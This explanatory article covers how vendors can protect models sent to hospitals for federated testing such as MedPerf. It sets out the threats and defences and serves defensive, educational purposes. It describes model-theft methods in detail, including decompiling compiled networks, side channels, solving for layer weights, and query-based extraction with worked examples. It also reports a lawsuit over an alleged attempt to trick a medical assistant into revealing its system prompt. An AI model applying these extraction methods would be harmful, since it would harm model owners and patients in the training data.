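# Protecting an AI model from extraction of its code, weights and training data during federated testing

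## Who holds what when a model is tested at outside sites

In federated evaluation, several organisations test the same AI model on data that each keeps on its own computers, and send back only the results. The best-documented examples come from medicine, where patient records are hard to move. Moving the model instead protects the test data but exposes the model. A model consists of weights, which are numbers that a developer sets during training, and the code that runs them. Both can be very valuable to the organisation that built them (the model owner). The weights can also contain traces of the training records. The hospital, auditor or government institute that runs the test (the test party) gets some access to the model. With enough access, it could copy the model, reverse-engineer the code or learn things about the people in the training data.

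### Why the model travels

Developers want outside tests because a model that does well on its developer's own data often does worse elsewhere. Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and labelling habits. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of a model that reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another.

Hospitals mostly can't pool their data in one place, although doing so would solve the problem. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why. A hospital that shares scans is liable if somebody steals or misuses them. It must also comply with privacy law, such as HIPAA in the United States or the GDPR in Europe, and patients may object even when the sharing is legal. Extracting, reformatting, de-identifying and labelling the scans costs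 money, and the data agreement alone often takes several months or more. The hospital may also carry most of the risk while the developer collects most of the profit.

Federated evaluation takes its technical setup from federated learning, and the two are easily confused. In federated learning, each site trains an unfinished model on local data and sends the changed weights to a central server, which merges the changes and sends out a new version for the next round. In federated evaluation, the owner completes the model before sending it out, and each site returns a score. MLCommons, the non-profit engineering consortium behind the main medical platform, expects a full medical study to need both federated learning to train the model and federated evaluation to assess it.

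Federated evaluation is much safer than federated learning for patients at the test site. Karargyris and colleagues note that performance metrics generally hold orders of magnitude less information than weight updates, and that the test can run with no network connection. The model owner's position is different, because hospitals in a federated learning project usually build the model together, whereas a vendor in a federated test gives a finished product to organisations that had no part in making it. An earlier preprint, *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021), stated that restricting the work to evaluation would also minimise the risk of intellectual property theft. Two years later, the group wrote more cautiously that submitting models to evaluation sites "may pose a different type of risk", which is closer to the truth.

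### MedPerf's original workflow

MedPerf is an open-source platform for testing medical models at many hospitals. It has four roles. A benchmark committee, which may include regulators, clinicians and patient groups, picks the clinical task and the metrics. Data owners, usually hospitals, supply the test cases. Model owners supply the models, and a platform provider such as MLCommons runs the central server. All the software is packaged in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run on somebody else's machine. One container prepares the data, another holds the model and a third computes the metrics.

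A test under the original design goes like this:

1. The committee uploads reference versions of the three containers to an online registry such as DockerHub and registers the benchmark with the MedPerf server. A MedPerf administrator approves it.
2. The model owner packs the trained model into a container with a single function, "infer", uploads it to a registry and registers it. The server keeps no model code. It records where to find the container and how to verify it, using a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
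3. The hospital runs the preparation container on its own scans, checks and labels them, and registers the dataset without uploading it.
4. MedPerf's client software, running at the hospital, downloads the model container. Staff review it and approve the run, and the model then writes its predictions to the hospital's own storage.
5. The metrics container compares the predictions with the hospital's labels and writes a results file.
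6. Somebody at the hospital looks at the results and decides whether to upload them.

*Running Evaluation (Command Line Interface)*, a guide from the neuro-oncology cooperative group RANO for hospitals in a later brain tumour study, lists the commands for all this. The client fetches the model containers, runs them one after another, and keeps each result on the local machine until the hospital submits it. A hospital with 50 patients, each scanned twice, should expect about 33 hours of computing after the initial compatibility test. The guide's eight steps end with uploading the results and do not include deleting the models.

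The largest published test of this kind is the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents, with 2,625 test cases. Only five of the models were new submissions; the organisers took the other 36 from a 2021 competition. Twenty-four of the institutions were new, and eight came from the 2021 competition's test set. Setting up the software took several weeks, and technical faults prevented five institutions from running all the models. The best models scored much alike within any one hospital, but their scores varied far more between hospitals, which a central test could have missed.

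A hospital that ran the full set had 41 models built by other people on its hardware. This mattered little in FeTS, because the models were research entries and the organisers kept the open ones in a shared store anyway. A company takes a bigger risk if it sends its commercial product through the same six steps.

The hospital holds the container, including the model's weights and code, and can read every prediction. Only metrics leave the hospital, so it can end up knowing more about the model's mistakes than the people who made it. Zenk and colleagues note that, for privacy reasons, the organisers often could not access individual images and predictions, which limited their study of why models failed.

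MedPerf's safeguards protect the hospital and its patients from a harmful model, but none of them prevents a dishonest hospital from extracting the model. In the 2021 design, model code runs with no network access and restricted access to files, a system administrator approves every run and upload, and the hospital's IT staff can examine the code with ordinary security tools. This examination works only if the hospital can read the code.

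In 2023, Karargyris and colleagues described the privacy of the original training data as "currently out of scope" and left it to model owners, who could, for example, train with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can affect the model. Their roadmap listed model protection as "in development". They also planned standard terms of use that would prohibit reverse engineering a model or extracting data from it, though such a ban does not make copying technically harder.

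Two ways to protect the model were already known. The owner can keep the model on its own server and answer queries over the internet, and the 2023 design allows for this with a container that only forwards requests. But the hospital then has to send its images to that server. Google DeepMind (2026) described the same dilemma in outside tests of its own models, where either the evaluators had to hand over their test questions or the company had to hand over its weights. The other way is to run the test in an enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer that the machine's operator can't read. MedPerf has also offered this option since August 2026.

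### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to test a vendor's program on 1,000 of its own chest X-rays before buying it. The program gives a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. It uses DenseNet-121, a standard published design for image recognition. With 14 outputs in its last layer, the model has about 7 million weights. At four bytes per weight, the file is about 28 megabytes, small enough to send as a couple of email attachments.

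*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* reports tests of a DenseNet-121 chest X-ray model on images from several institutions. The paper starts from the problem that such a test needs both private patient data and a company's commercial model.

### What the owner can lose, and to whom

The vendor's most obvious asset is the weights, because anyone who has them and can load them has the product. The architecture, or arrangement of layers, is public in this example, though in other models it is worth keeping secret. The inference code resizes and normalises the image before it enters the network, then turns the network's raw outputs into findings. This code can matter a good deal. The FeTS entries differed mostly in architecture, post-processing and how they combined several networks, so the competitors evidently saw room for gains there. A language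 model may also have a system prompt, a set of written instructions that its owner places ahead of the user's question, but the X-ray classifier has none.

The vendor ships the model's weights to the hospital in a container, but not the training data, which here consists of old X-rays. Someone with the weights may still be able to recover some of those X-rays, and part of the harm would then fall on patients who never heard of the test.

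The vendor faces three kinds of adversary. A curious tester follows the agreed procedure but studies any material it can access along the way, such as saved predictions or readable files. A malicious tester breaks the procedure and may feed the model specially made images, run it millions of times or steal the container. The third is an intruder who breaks into the network of an honest hospital.

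How much the testers themselves matter depends on who takes part. In 2021 the MedPerf team relied partly on social trust and gave priority to closed groups with existing relationships and contracts. Members of the same project now plan for marketplaces where the owners of models and data may have no established trust in each other (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025, *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*).

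A contract does not protect against intruders, and the risk from them grows with the number of sites. Every site that receives the container has the same weights, so one break-in is enough to expose them. If each of *n* sites has an independent chance *p* of a break-in, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1%, chosen only for illustration, that chance is about 28% for 32 sites and about 40% for the 51 institutions that had joined the follow-up to FeTS by August 2024.

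### Access levels

How much these adversaries can do depends on what the test party can access. The table lists the levels of access for the X-ray test, from least to most.

| Access level | What the hospital has after testing 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Summary score | 14 performance figures, one per finding |
| Labels | 14,000 yes-or-no answers |
| Probabilities | 14,000 numbers between 0 and 1 |
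| Internal activations | About 1 million further numbers, if the hospital sees the last hidden layer (1,024 values per image) |
| Weights and code | About 7 million weights, the program, and answers for any other image it cares to try |

Each level includes the ones above it. A hospital with the probabilities can apply the vendor's cut-offs to get the labels, then compare the labels with its own diagnoses to get the score. Logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, don't need a separate row. In a classifier that scores each finding separately, the logit is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so anyone with the unrounded probability *p* can calculate it.

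For the first four rows, the owner can run the model on its own machine and set a query budget, a maximum number of inputs. In the last row, the hospital has the container, so the figure of 1,000 images only describes what the hospital agreed to do. Under MedPerf's original design, every test site is in this last row.

Writers on AI evaluation usually distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree on what the terms cover. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box access means sending queries and seeing outputs, and grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, including activations and log-probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves white-box access for full activations, weights and architecture, and puts source code and training data in a separate "outside-the-box" category. In *AI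 Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers logs, system prompts and records of the model's actions but not the internals, and white-box access includes the training data.

Because these definitions differ, a vendor that signs an agreement for "grey-box access" has agreed to show its model's activations under one definition and its system prompt under another. A MedPerf hospital, which holds the weights but no training data, fits none of the three classes in the forensics paper. An agreement that lists the outputs and files to be shared avoids this ambiguity.

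### Which attack yields which asset

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction as separate privacy attacks. Federated testing adds the risk of reverse engineering, because outside sites may receive the software itself. The table below splits data reconstruction in two, because extracting data from a classifier is quite different from extracting it from a text or image generator.

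| Attack | What the attacker does | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Takes apart the delivered software, or observes the machine while the model runs | Inference code, architecture, weights, and the system prompt if the package contains one |
| Model extraction | Builds a copy from the model's answers to queries | A substitute for the model, exact or approximate, without the original code |
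| Membership inference | Checks whether the model treats a given record as familiar | Whether that record was in the training data |
| Property inference | Looks for signs of the training set's overall make-up | A fact about the whole set, such as the share of patients over 70 |
| Model inversion | Works back from the model's outputs or internals to likely inputs | Features of the training data, or of a person represented in it |
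| Training-data extraction | Gets a generative model to produce what it memorised | Passages or images from the training data |

The X-ray classifier is open to every attack here except the last. It produces 14 numbers and can't recite anything.

Model inversion recovers information about training data. Karargyris and colleagues define it as an attack in which "a model is used to reconstruct its training data". The term causes the most confusion because it suggests running the model backwards to get its source code. A successful inversion of the X-ray program might give a blurry chest image or some attribute of a patient, but it would not give any of the code that resizes the images. An attacker who wants the code has to reverse engineer the software.

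A vendor that confuses theft of the model with leakage of its training data may choose the wrong protection. Scrambling the code in the container makes the software harder to read, but the hospital still gets 14 probabilities per image and can try to reconstruct training data from them through model inversion. Training with differential privacy limits what the model reveals about any one patient, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the 28-megabyte weights file.

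The attacks also build on one another. A tester who extracts the weights from the container can then try membership inference and inversion with a full view of the network and unlimited queries. Karargyris and colleagues note that keeping the model private also mitigates inversion. Once a model is at the hospital, its protection therefore depends largely on how hard it is to extract the weights from the container.

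## Reverse engineering a model delivered to the test site

Reverse engineering a model means working out its code, architecture or weights from the delivered software, or from how the machine behaves while the software runs. A hospital that copies the X-ray container to another computer can use the program only as the vendor built it. If the hospital reverse engineered the container and recovered the weights in a standard format and readable inference code, it could retrain the network on its own scans or build it into another product.

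Unlike reverse engineering, model extraction needs only the model's answers, so it works even if the model never leaves the vendor's server. It usually produces an approximate copy, whereas reverse engineering can recover the original weights.

### What the machine's operator can read

*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model theft from phones and other devices, groups attacks by whether the attacker examines the software package, the device's memory, signals between hardware components, or the model's answers. A hospital that runs a container on its own computer can examine all four.

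The package is the easiest part to reverse engineer, because anyone who can run a container can usually unpack it. Developers often ship inference code as readable Python and normally store the weights in a separate file. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, explain why such a file is easier to take than ordinary software. An ordinary program is compiled into machine instructions alone, whereas a model usually stays in a structured file that lists its layers and weights, which a separate program, the inference engine, reads to run the model. Developers mostly use a few well-known engines, many of them open source, and each engine's files have recognisable markings.

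Guyomard and colleagues of the French company Skyld AI used such a marking to find the model in SafetyCore, a Google service that detects nudity in images on Android phones. They then converted the model into a format that let them analyse and attack it.

Nayan and colleagues write that a model stolen from a phone app may be of little use, partly because the thief has to work out what input it takes and what its outputs mean. A test site doesn't have this problem, because the vendor has to explain how to feed in the X-rays and read the 14 probabilities.

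### Why encryption stops working when the model runs

The vendor can encrypt the weights file, which protects the model in an online registry, in transit to the hospital and on a stolen disk. Encryption is also fast. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues encrypted a one-megabyte model file in 0.05 seconds and decrypted it in 0.02 seconds. At that rate, the 28-megabyte X-ray model would take less than two seconds to encrypt and less than two seconds to decrypt.

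To score an image, though, the processor has to calculate with the actual weights, and it can't do this while they are under ordinary encryption. The software therefore decrypts them into memory first. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can read that memory or intercept the decrypted model as the software passes it to the inference engine. Extra layers of encryption don't prevent this, because the software has to remove them all. Nayan and colleagues describe an earlier tool, ModelXtractor, that recovered models from memory despite three layers of encryption.

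To run an encrypted model, the software needs the decryption key. Some app developers have shipped the key in the same package as the model, where an attacker can find it. A vendor could instead keep the key on its own server and release it only for an approved test. An intruder who stole the container from the hospital's disk could then not decrypt the model, and the vendor could refuse later runs. But during the approved test, the decrypted weights would still be in the memory of the hospital's computer. To avoid that, the vendor needs an enclave or a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

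### What happened to models on phones

The largest studies of delivered models are of phone apps. Sun and colleagues, in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), analysed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and US app markets. Of the apps that ran machine learning on the phone, 41% left their models unprotected. Many of the others had weak protection; for example, several apps used the same encrypted model. The team could easily recover encrypted models too.

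Nayan and colleagues ran a similar study of about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. They could extract 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, directly from the package. The share is higher for all models because developers often reuse a model in many apps, and unprotected models appear more often. The success rate rose over the four years of the study, although more defences had become available.

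Lack of research doesn't explain this. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Nayan and colleagues suspect that the defences don't fit what developers use. Many work only with one company's products, and the few research tools concentrate on the TensorFlow framework, although only about 7% of the models Nayan and colleagues collected were pure TensorFlow.

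Extraction from memory was much less successful. Nayan and colleagues found 27 distinct encrypted models in formats that ModelXtractor could handle, picked 10 at random, and recovered no complete, useful model from them. Some apps didn't allow the monitoring tool to attach, and others never ran their model. Several required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country first. The tool also had trouble finding where a model started and ended in memory.

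This result is less reassuring for a vendor than it looks, because a hospital has permission to run the model and doesn't need to trick an app into starting it. The hospital would still have to find the weights in memory, which takes some skill if the vendor uses an unusual format. But it only has to do this for one model, and it can try as often as it likes.

The 34% and 49% figures don't apply to hospitals either. They mostly measure how many app developers took no precautions, and a company selling a medical product may well be more careful.

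### Recovering a network from a compiled program

The vendor can also replace the recognisable model file with a machine-code program, using a deep learning compiler such as the open-source TVM. Developers mainly do this for speed, but compiling also makes the model harder to read.

Researchers have written decompilers to undo this step. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and Wang, 2022) presents BTD, a decompiler for programs that run on x86 processors, which are found in most PCs and servers. BTD recovered the network's operations, their arrangement and nearly identical weights, even from fully optimised programs. The recovered network could be recompiled into a program that behaved identically.

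Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, gave part of the work to a language model. Their tool works roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose decompiler turns the machine code into rough source code. Each network operation, or group of merged operations, has its own function in the program.
2. The tool works out the size of each function's inputs and outputs, which narrows down what the function could be. Where this isn't enough, the language model reads the code and identifies the operation.
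3. The tool runs the program on any valid input and watches the memory. It can then see how the functions connect and copy out the weights.
4. It rebuilds the network in PyTorch, a standard framework, and looks for errors by comparing intermediate values with those in the original program.

Li and colleagues tested 96 programs compiled from 12 image networks. From the 88 programs whose weights had full precision, the tool rebuilt nearly identical networks. It occasionally misidentified operations, and the researchers corrected some of these mistakes by hand. In timed tests on four of the networks, identifying the operations and their settings took between 41 seconds and about five minutes. One of those, Inception v1, has 7 million weights, about as many as the X-ray classifier.

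The other eight programs were harder because the compiler had quantised them, meaning that it had stored the weights as small integers to save space. A common method stores each weight *w* as an integer *q*, along with a scale *s* and a zero point *z*, so that

*w* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*).

If *s* is 0.01 and *z* is 7, the integer 57 stands for a weight of 0.5. Guyomard and colleagues point out that quantisation is not a security measure, since anyone who has the integer, *s* and *z* can approximate the original weight.

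In a compiled program, however, the scales can be hard to tell apart from other multiplications. For programs with different scales in different layers, Li and colleagues kept the recovered integers and trained only the missing multipliers, using the program's answers to 5,000 images. The rebuilt networks chose the same class as the original, out of 1,000, at least 73% of the time. Networks with all their weights trained from scratch on the same images agreed with the original at most 0.6% of the time. Agreement was lower for programs with a single global scale, with a minimum of 26.4%. The average across all eight programs was 72%.

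A copy with only a 26% match would be useless as a diagnostic product, so quantisation hindered the attack in some cases. For full-precision networks, compilation offered hardly any protection against an attacker who could run the program and watch its memory, as a hospital can. None of the 12 networks was a language model, and the largest had 138 million weights, so the results are weaker evidence about bigger systems.

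### AI and the remaining code

The vendor's program also contains code that prepares the images and interprets the network's output. Unlike a neural network, this code isn't built from a standard list of operations, so decompiling it used to take a lot of skilled labour.

AI has greatly reduced that labour. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs. Such projects had taken volunteer teams years. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), the task suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check the rebuilt code against the original. An agent can therefore try repeatedly without a person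 reviewing each attempt.

A hospital with the X-ray container could do the same. It could run the original and rebuilt programs on the same 1,000 images and compare all 14,000 probabilities. This check might miss code that only runs for an unusual scanner, but the hospital could also compare the machine instructions or create more test images. The X-ray code is probably much smaller than a commercial game's.

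Video games are only indirect evidence about medical software, but a vendor can no longer count on the tedium of decompilation to keep its inference code secret. Reading the code does not reveal the model's 7 million trained weights, which an attacker still has to get from a file, from memory or from the model's behaviour.

### Timing and memory traces

An attacker who can't read the memory may still learn about the model from side channels, which are indirect signs of a computation such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory access. A large layer takes longer than a small one and moves more data, so the sequence of delays and memory accesses can reveal the network's layout.

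Nayan and colleagues review many such attacks. DeepRecon reconstructs a network's architecture by timing responses from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. Cache Telepathy can also find details such as the number of neurons in a layer. Both require the attacker's program to share some memory with the program running the model. Other attacks also recover the weights. The Hermes Attack, for example, records unencrypted traffic on the connection to the graphics processor and recovers the whole model, with the same weights as the original.

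These attacks have proved hard to use outside the laboratory. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of DeepSniffer, which infers a network's structure from memory and bus activity, but the tool failed on models from real apps because the log files were incompatible. They couldn't test DeepSteal, which disturbs memory to infer weights, on the models they had collected because it supported only four types of hardware, all outdated. They also doubt that most attackers could get close enough to the victim's program and record the data without being detected. This doubt doesn't extend to a test site, because it owns the machine that runs the model.

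A trace of the X-ray classifier's layers would reveal very little, because DenseNet-121 is a published design. The risk is greater for a vendor whose architecture is secret. Side channels also matter more once the vendor has blocked easier attacks, for example by using an enclave.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation makes software hard to understand without stopping it from working. A vendor can remove descriptive names, convert the model file into program code or add misleading operations. One tool, MMGuard, adds an extra input to the network so a stolen copy gives wrong answers unless the user supplies a secret token.

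The model must give correct answers at the test site, so the running program must have the token. Nayan and colleagues conclude that an attacker can bypass obfuscation and encryption by analysing the program as it runs. Results on compiled networks support this. Li and colleagues' decompiler still worked after they removed the descriptive names from all 96 of their test programs.

Obfuscation helps against thieves who collect models in bulk and won't spend days on any one of them. Nayan and colleagues rate package-level defences as effective against such thieves. An intruder who breaks into a hospital and takes whatever files are there might be one of them, but a competitor who wants this particular X-ray program would not.

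Scrambling the code also makes it hard for the hospital's IT staff to check it for anything harmful before they run it. They have to trust the vendor or do some reverse engineering themselves.

### Protecting only some of the layers

Enclaves on phones and similar devices often have little memory and run models slowly. Several research systems therefore put only part of a model in the enclave. DarkneTZ puts selected layers there. Slalom keeps the nonlinear steps inside, masks the data, and sends the heavy linear arithmetic to a faster processor outside.

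Everything outside the enclave is open to the operator unless the owner disguises it, and the data that crosses the boundary can give away the rest. Suppose that the X-ray vendor protects only the last layer. This layer receives 1,024 activations, *h*₁ to *h*₁₀₂₄, from the unprotected part of the network. For each finding, it computes

logit = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*h*₁₀₂₄ + *b*.

The hospital can read the activations from its own computer's memory and calculate the logit from the unrounded probability. Each image then gives one equation for the 1,024 unknown weights and the unknown constant *b*, so 1,025 images with sufficiently varied activations are enough to solve for all of them. The same images work for all 14 findings. The agreed test already uses 1,000 images, so the hospital would need only 25 more. The vendor would have protected only about 14,000 of its 7 million weights,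 and the hospital could recover all of those.

Rounding the probabilities would make the solution less exact, and protecting several layers would rule out this simple algebra. ShadowNet also scrambles the weights of the layers outside the enclave. Nayan and colleagues reproduced its published results on three small networks in an emulated enclave, but couldn't test it on their collected models. Setting it up took a lot of manual work, including splitting the model, generating new weights and writing two applications. For a model of only 28 megabytes, it would be simpler to put the entire model in an enclave, if the hospital's hardware has one.

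### Trade secret law

A vendor that can't hide its weights from the hospital can still forbid the hospital to take them. How much this helps depends partly on where the vendor and the hospital are located.

In the United States, federal law protects a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and the secrecy gives it economic value. It's illegal to acquire the secret by "improper means", which section 1839(6) of Title 18 of the US Code defines to include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not reverse engineering. If the hospital had bought the X-ray program without restrictions, it could take it apart without breaking trade secret law, although copyright law would still limit what it could copy.

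*Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) notes that the source code of a compiled program can remain a trade secret even after the company distributes the program to the public. A test container delivered under a confidentiality agreement should have a stronger claim to protection, since only the test sites receive it.

The agreement should contain both a duty of confidentiality and a ban on reverse engineering. The statute lists breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means but doesn't mention breach of a promise not to disassemble a product. If the hospital has promised only not to reverse engineer the model, it can argue that its conduct was still reverse engineering and that the vendor has only a contract claim. That claim may be enough, since a federal appeals court enforced a ban on reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), though another had refused to in *Vault v.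 Quaid* (1988).

In the European Union, Article 3 of the Trade Secrets Directive allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a publicly available product. They may do the same with a product lawfully in their possession, unless they have a "legally valid duty" to limit their acquisition of the trade secret. A test container isn't publicly available, but a hospital that lawfully possesses one could take it apart under this rule if it has no such duty.

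### How far a ban reaches in the EU

The standard terms that Karargyris and colleagues planned for MedPerf would prohibit reverse engineering. In the EU, part of such a ban is void, because Article 8 of the Software Directive voids any contract term that contradicts the rights in Articles 5(3) and 6. Article 5(3) lets a lawful user observe, study or test a program to find out the ideas and principles behind it, while running it in ways the user is entitled to. Article 6 allows decompilation if it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with other programs. The user may decompile only the parts needed for this, and may not use the results to write a program that is substantially similar in its expression.

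The EU Court of Justice applied Article 5(3) in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012). It held that a software company can't use its licence to stop a customer from working out a program's ideas and principles while using the program in ways the licence permits.

The table applies these rules to a hospital that has agreed not to reverse engineer the X-ray program.

| What the hospital does | Does the ban hold? | Why |
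|---|---|---|
| Observes the program during the agreed test to learn how it works | No | Article 5(3) protects this |
| Decompiles the parts it needs to connect its own image viewer | No, if it meets all the conditions | Article 6 protects this |
| Decompiles the code to build a competing X-ray program | Yes, in most cases | Copying the product's methods isn't needed for interoperability |
| Decompiles the container to look for malicious code | Probably | Article 6 covers only interoperability |
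| Copies the weights out of memory | Probably | The weights are neither ideas nor principles, and the hospital doesn't need them to connect other software |

The last answer is the least certain, because the directive covers "computer programs" and doesn't specify whether trained weights are part of one. If they aren't, the directive's exceptions don't apply to them, and the vendor can rely on ordinary contract law. Even if they are, the hospital would have trouble justifying a full copy of the weights under either exception.

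A blanket ban on reverse engineering could forbid a hospital from checking someone else's software for malicious code before running it, which is a sensible precaution. The agreement should expressly allow this check and require the hospital to keep its findings confidential.

### OpenEvidence and the system prompt

A recent group of US lawsuits might have settled whether questioning an AI model counts as reverse engineering. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI assistant for medical professionals, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025, accusing a Pathway co-founder of trying to trick the assistant into revealing its system prompt. That June, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to the legal news site JD Supra, Pathway argued that entering prompts through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering.

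The court never decided the point, because OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case. But OpenEvidence had already dropped its trade secret and copyright claims there, according to the law firm Steptoe. The defendants had argued that the prompt wasn't secret if any member of the public could ask for it. OpenEvidence kept its contract claims, which survived another attempt to have them dismissed.

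On 20 October, Hughes reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026) that the two companies had settled. A third case, against Veracity Health, had settled a year earlier. The law firm Troutman (2025) asked whether a system prompt can still be a trade secret if the model freely outputs it, and these cases leave that question open.

If the vendor delivers a language model in a container with the system prompt in a file, the hospital can read the prompt from its own disk instead of extracting it by questioning the model. The hospital has also signed an agreement with the vendor, so the vendor can sue for breach of contract even if a court wouldn't treat the prompt as a trade secret.

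The breach could be harder to prove if a hospital copies the weights from its own computer's memory, because the vendor has no record of the copying. OpenEvidence, by contrast, could quote the suspicious questions in its complaint because people had typed them into its platform.

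## Copying a model from its answers

If the X-ray vendor keeps its model on its own server, the hospital can still try to copy the model from the answers it gets for its images, which is called model extraction. A few dozen answers can be enough to copy a very simple model, but copying even a tiny neural network exactly can take billions.

### Three goals

Attackers differ in how close a copy they need. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines three main goals. In the table, *f* is the original model, *g* is the copy, and *y* is the correct answer for an input *x*.

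| Goal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | A high chance that *g*(*x*) = *y* on typical cases |
| Fidelity | A high chance that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) on typical cases |
| Functional equivalence | *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input |

Suppose the vendor's model is right about pneumonia on 900 of the hospital's 1,000 images. A copy that is also right on 900, but makes its 100 mistakes on different images, has the same accuracy. Its fidelity is only 80%, because the two models disagree on 200 images.

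A competitor mostly cares about the copy's accuracy and would prefer that it not repeat the original's mistakes. Fidelity matters more to somebody who wants to practise on the copy before attacking the original, for example to find images that fool it.

Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the original. In many networks, the vendor could double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing any answer. An attacker who sees only answers can't tell which version the vendor has.

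The usual way to copy a model is to train a new one on the original's answers. This can give high accuracy, but Jagielski and colleagues found a limit to its fidelity. They copied a model that classifies small pictures of clothing, using the same starting weights and the same order of training images as the original. The only randomness left was in the graphics processor's arithmetic, yet the copy and the original agreed on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of random-noise images. An attacker who needs a functionally equivalent copy has to calculate the weights instead.

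### Solving for the weights of a logistic model

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models to copy this way. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability *p*. With two inputs,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*.

The left side is the logit. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this equation to solve for the weights. Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5. Three queries are enough:

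| Input | Probability returned | Logit | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | *w*₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

Rounding the probabilities to three decimals does little harm here. The attacker gets −0.996 for the second weight instead of −1.

A logistic model with *n* inputs has *n* + 1 unknowns, so copying it takes *n* + 1 suitable queries, however much data the owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy logistic models trained on a range of datasets. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input they tried. They also copied a digit recogniser that they had trained on Amazon's commercial service, using 650 queries in 70 seconds at a cost of seven cents.

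If the service returns only labels, with "yes" for any probability above 50%, the three inputs above give yes, yes and no. Countless models would do the same. But the attacker can look for the boundary between yes and no:

1. The answer is yes at (0, 0) and no at (0, 1), so the boundary lies somewhere between them. Testing the midpoint and halving the interval again and again leads to (0, 0.5), to within a thousandth after ten queries.
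2. A similar search between (0, 1), which gives no, and (1, 1), which gives yes, leads to (0.25, 1).
3. The boundary is the straight line through these two points, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 = 0.

This takes over 20 queries instead of three, and the attacker can then copy every yes-or-no answer but still doesn't know how confident the model is. For example, weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1 give the same line as the original, and therefore the same labels, but they give a probability of 0.731 at (0, 0) where the original gives 0.622.

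In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, this kind of search took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the model returned probabilities. They needed only 827 when they repeatedly retrained a copy and queried the original model on the inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain. The resulting copy matched the original on over 99% of inputs.

Copying a neural network takes more queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters almost perfectly in 11,125 queries when it returned probabilities. When such networks returned only labels, the copies matched the originals on about 99% of test cases after 108,200 queries on average.

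The X-ray classifier is far larger, with 7 million weights. It returns 14 numbers per image, so the hospital would need 500,000 images just to have as many equations as unknowns. The equations are also nonlinear, and a program that solves them by trial and improvement can get stuck on a wrong answer.

### Exact extraction from ReLU networks

Attackers can do better than this if the network uses ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of such a network changes in a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, when the slope changes abruptly. Each abrupt change reveals something about one neuron.

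Take a network with one input and one neuron,

*f*(*x*) = 3 × ReLU(2*x* − 4) + 1.

The output is 1 for any *x* up to 2, then rises by 6 for each unit increase in *x*. An attacker who has found the kink and measured the slope can write down 6 × ReLU(*x* − 2) + 1, which has different weights from the original model but is functionally equivalent.

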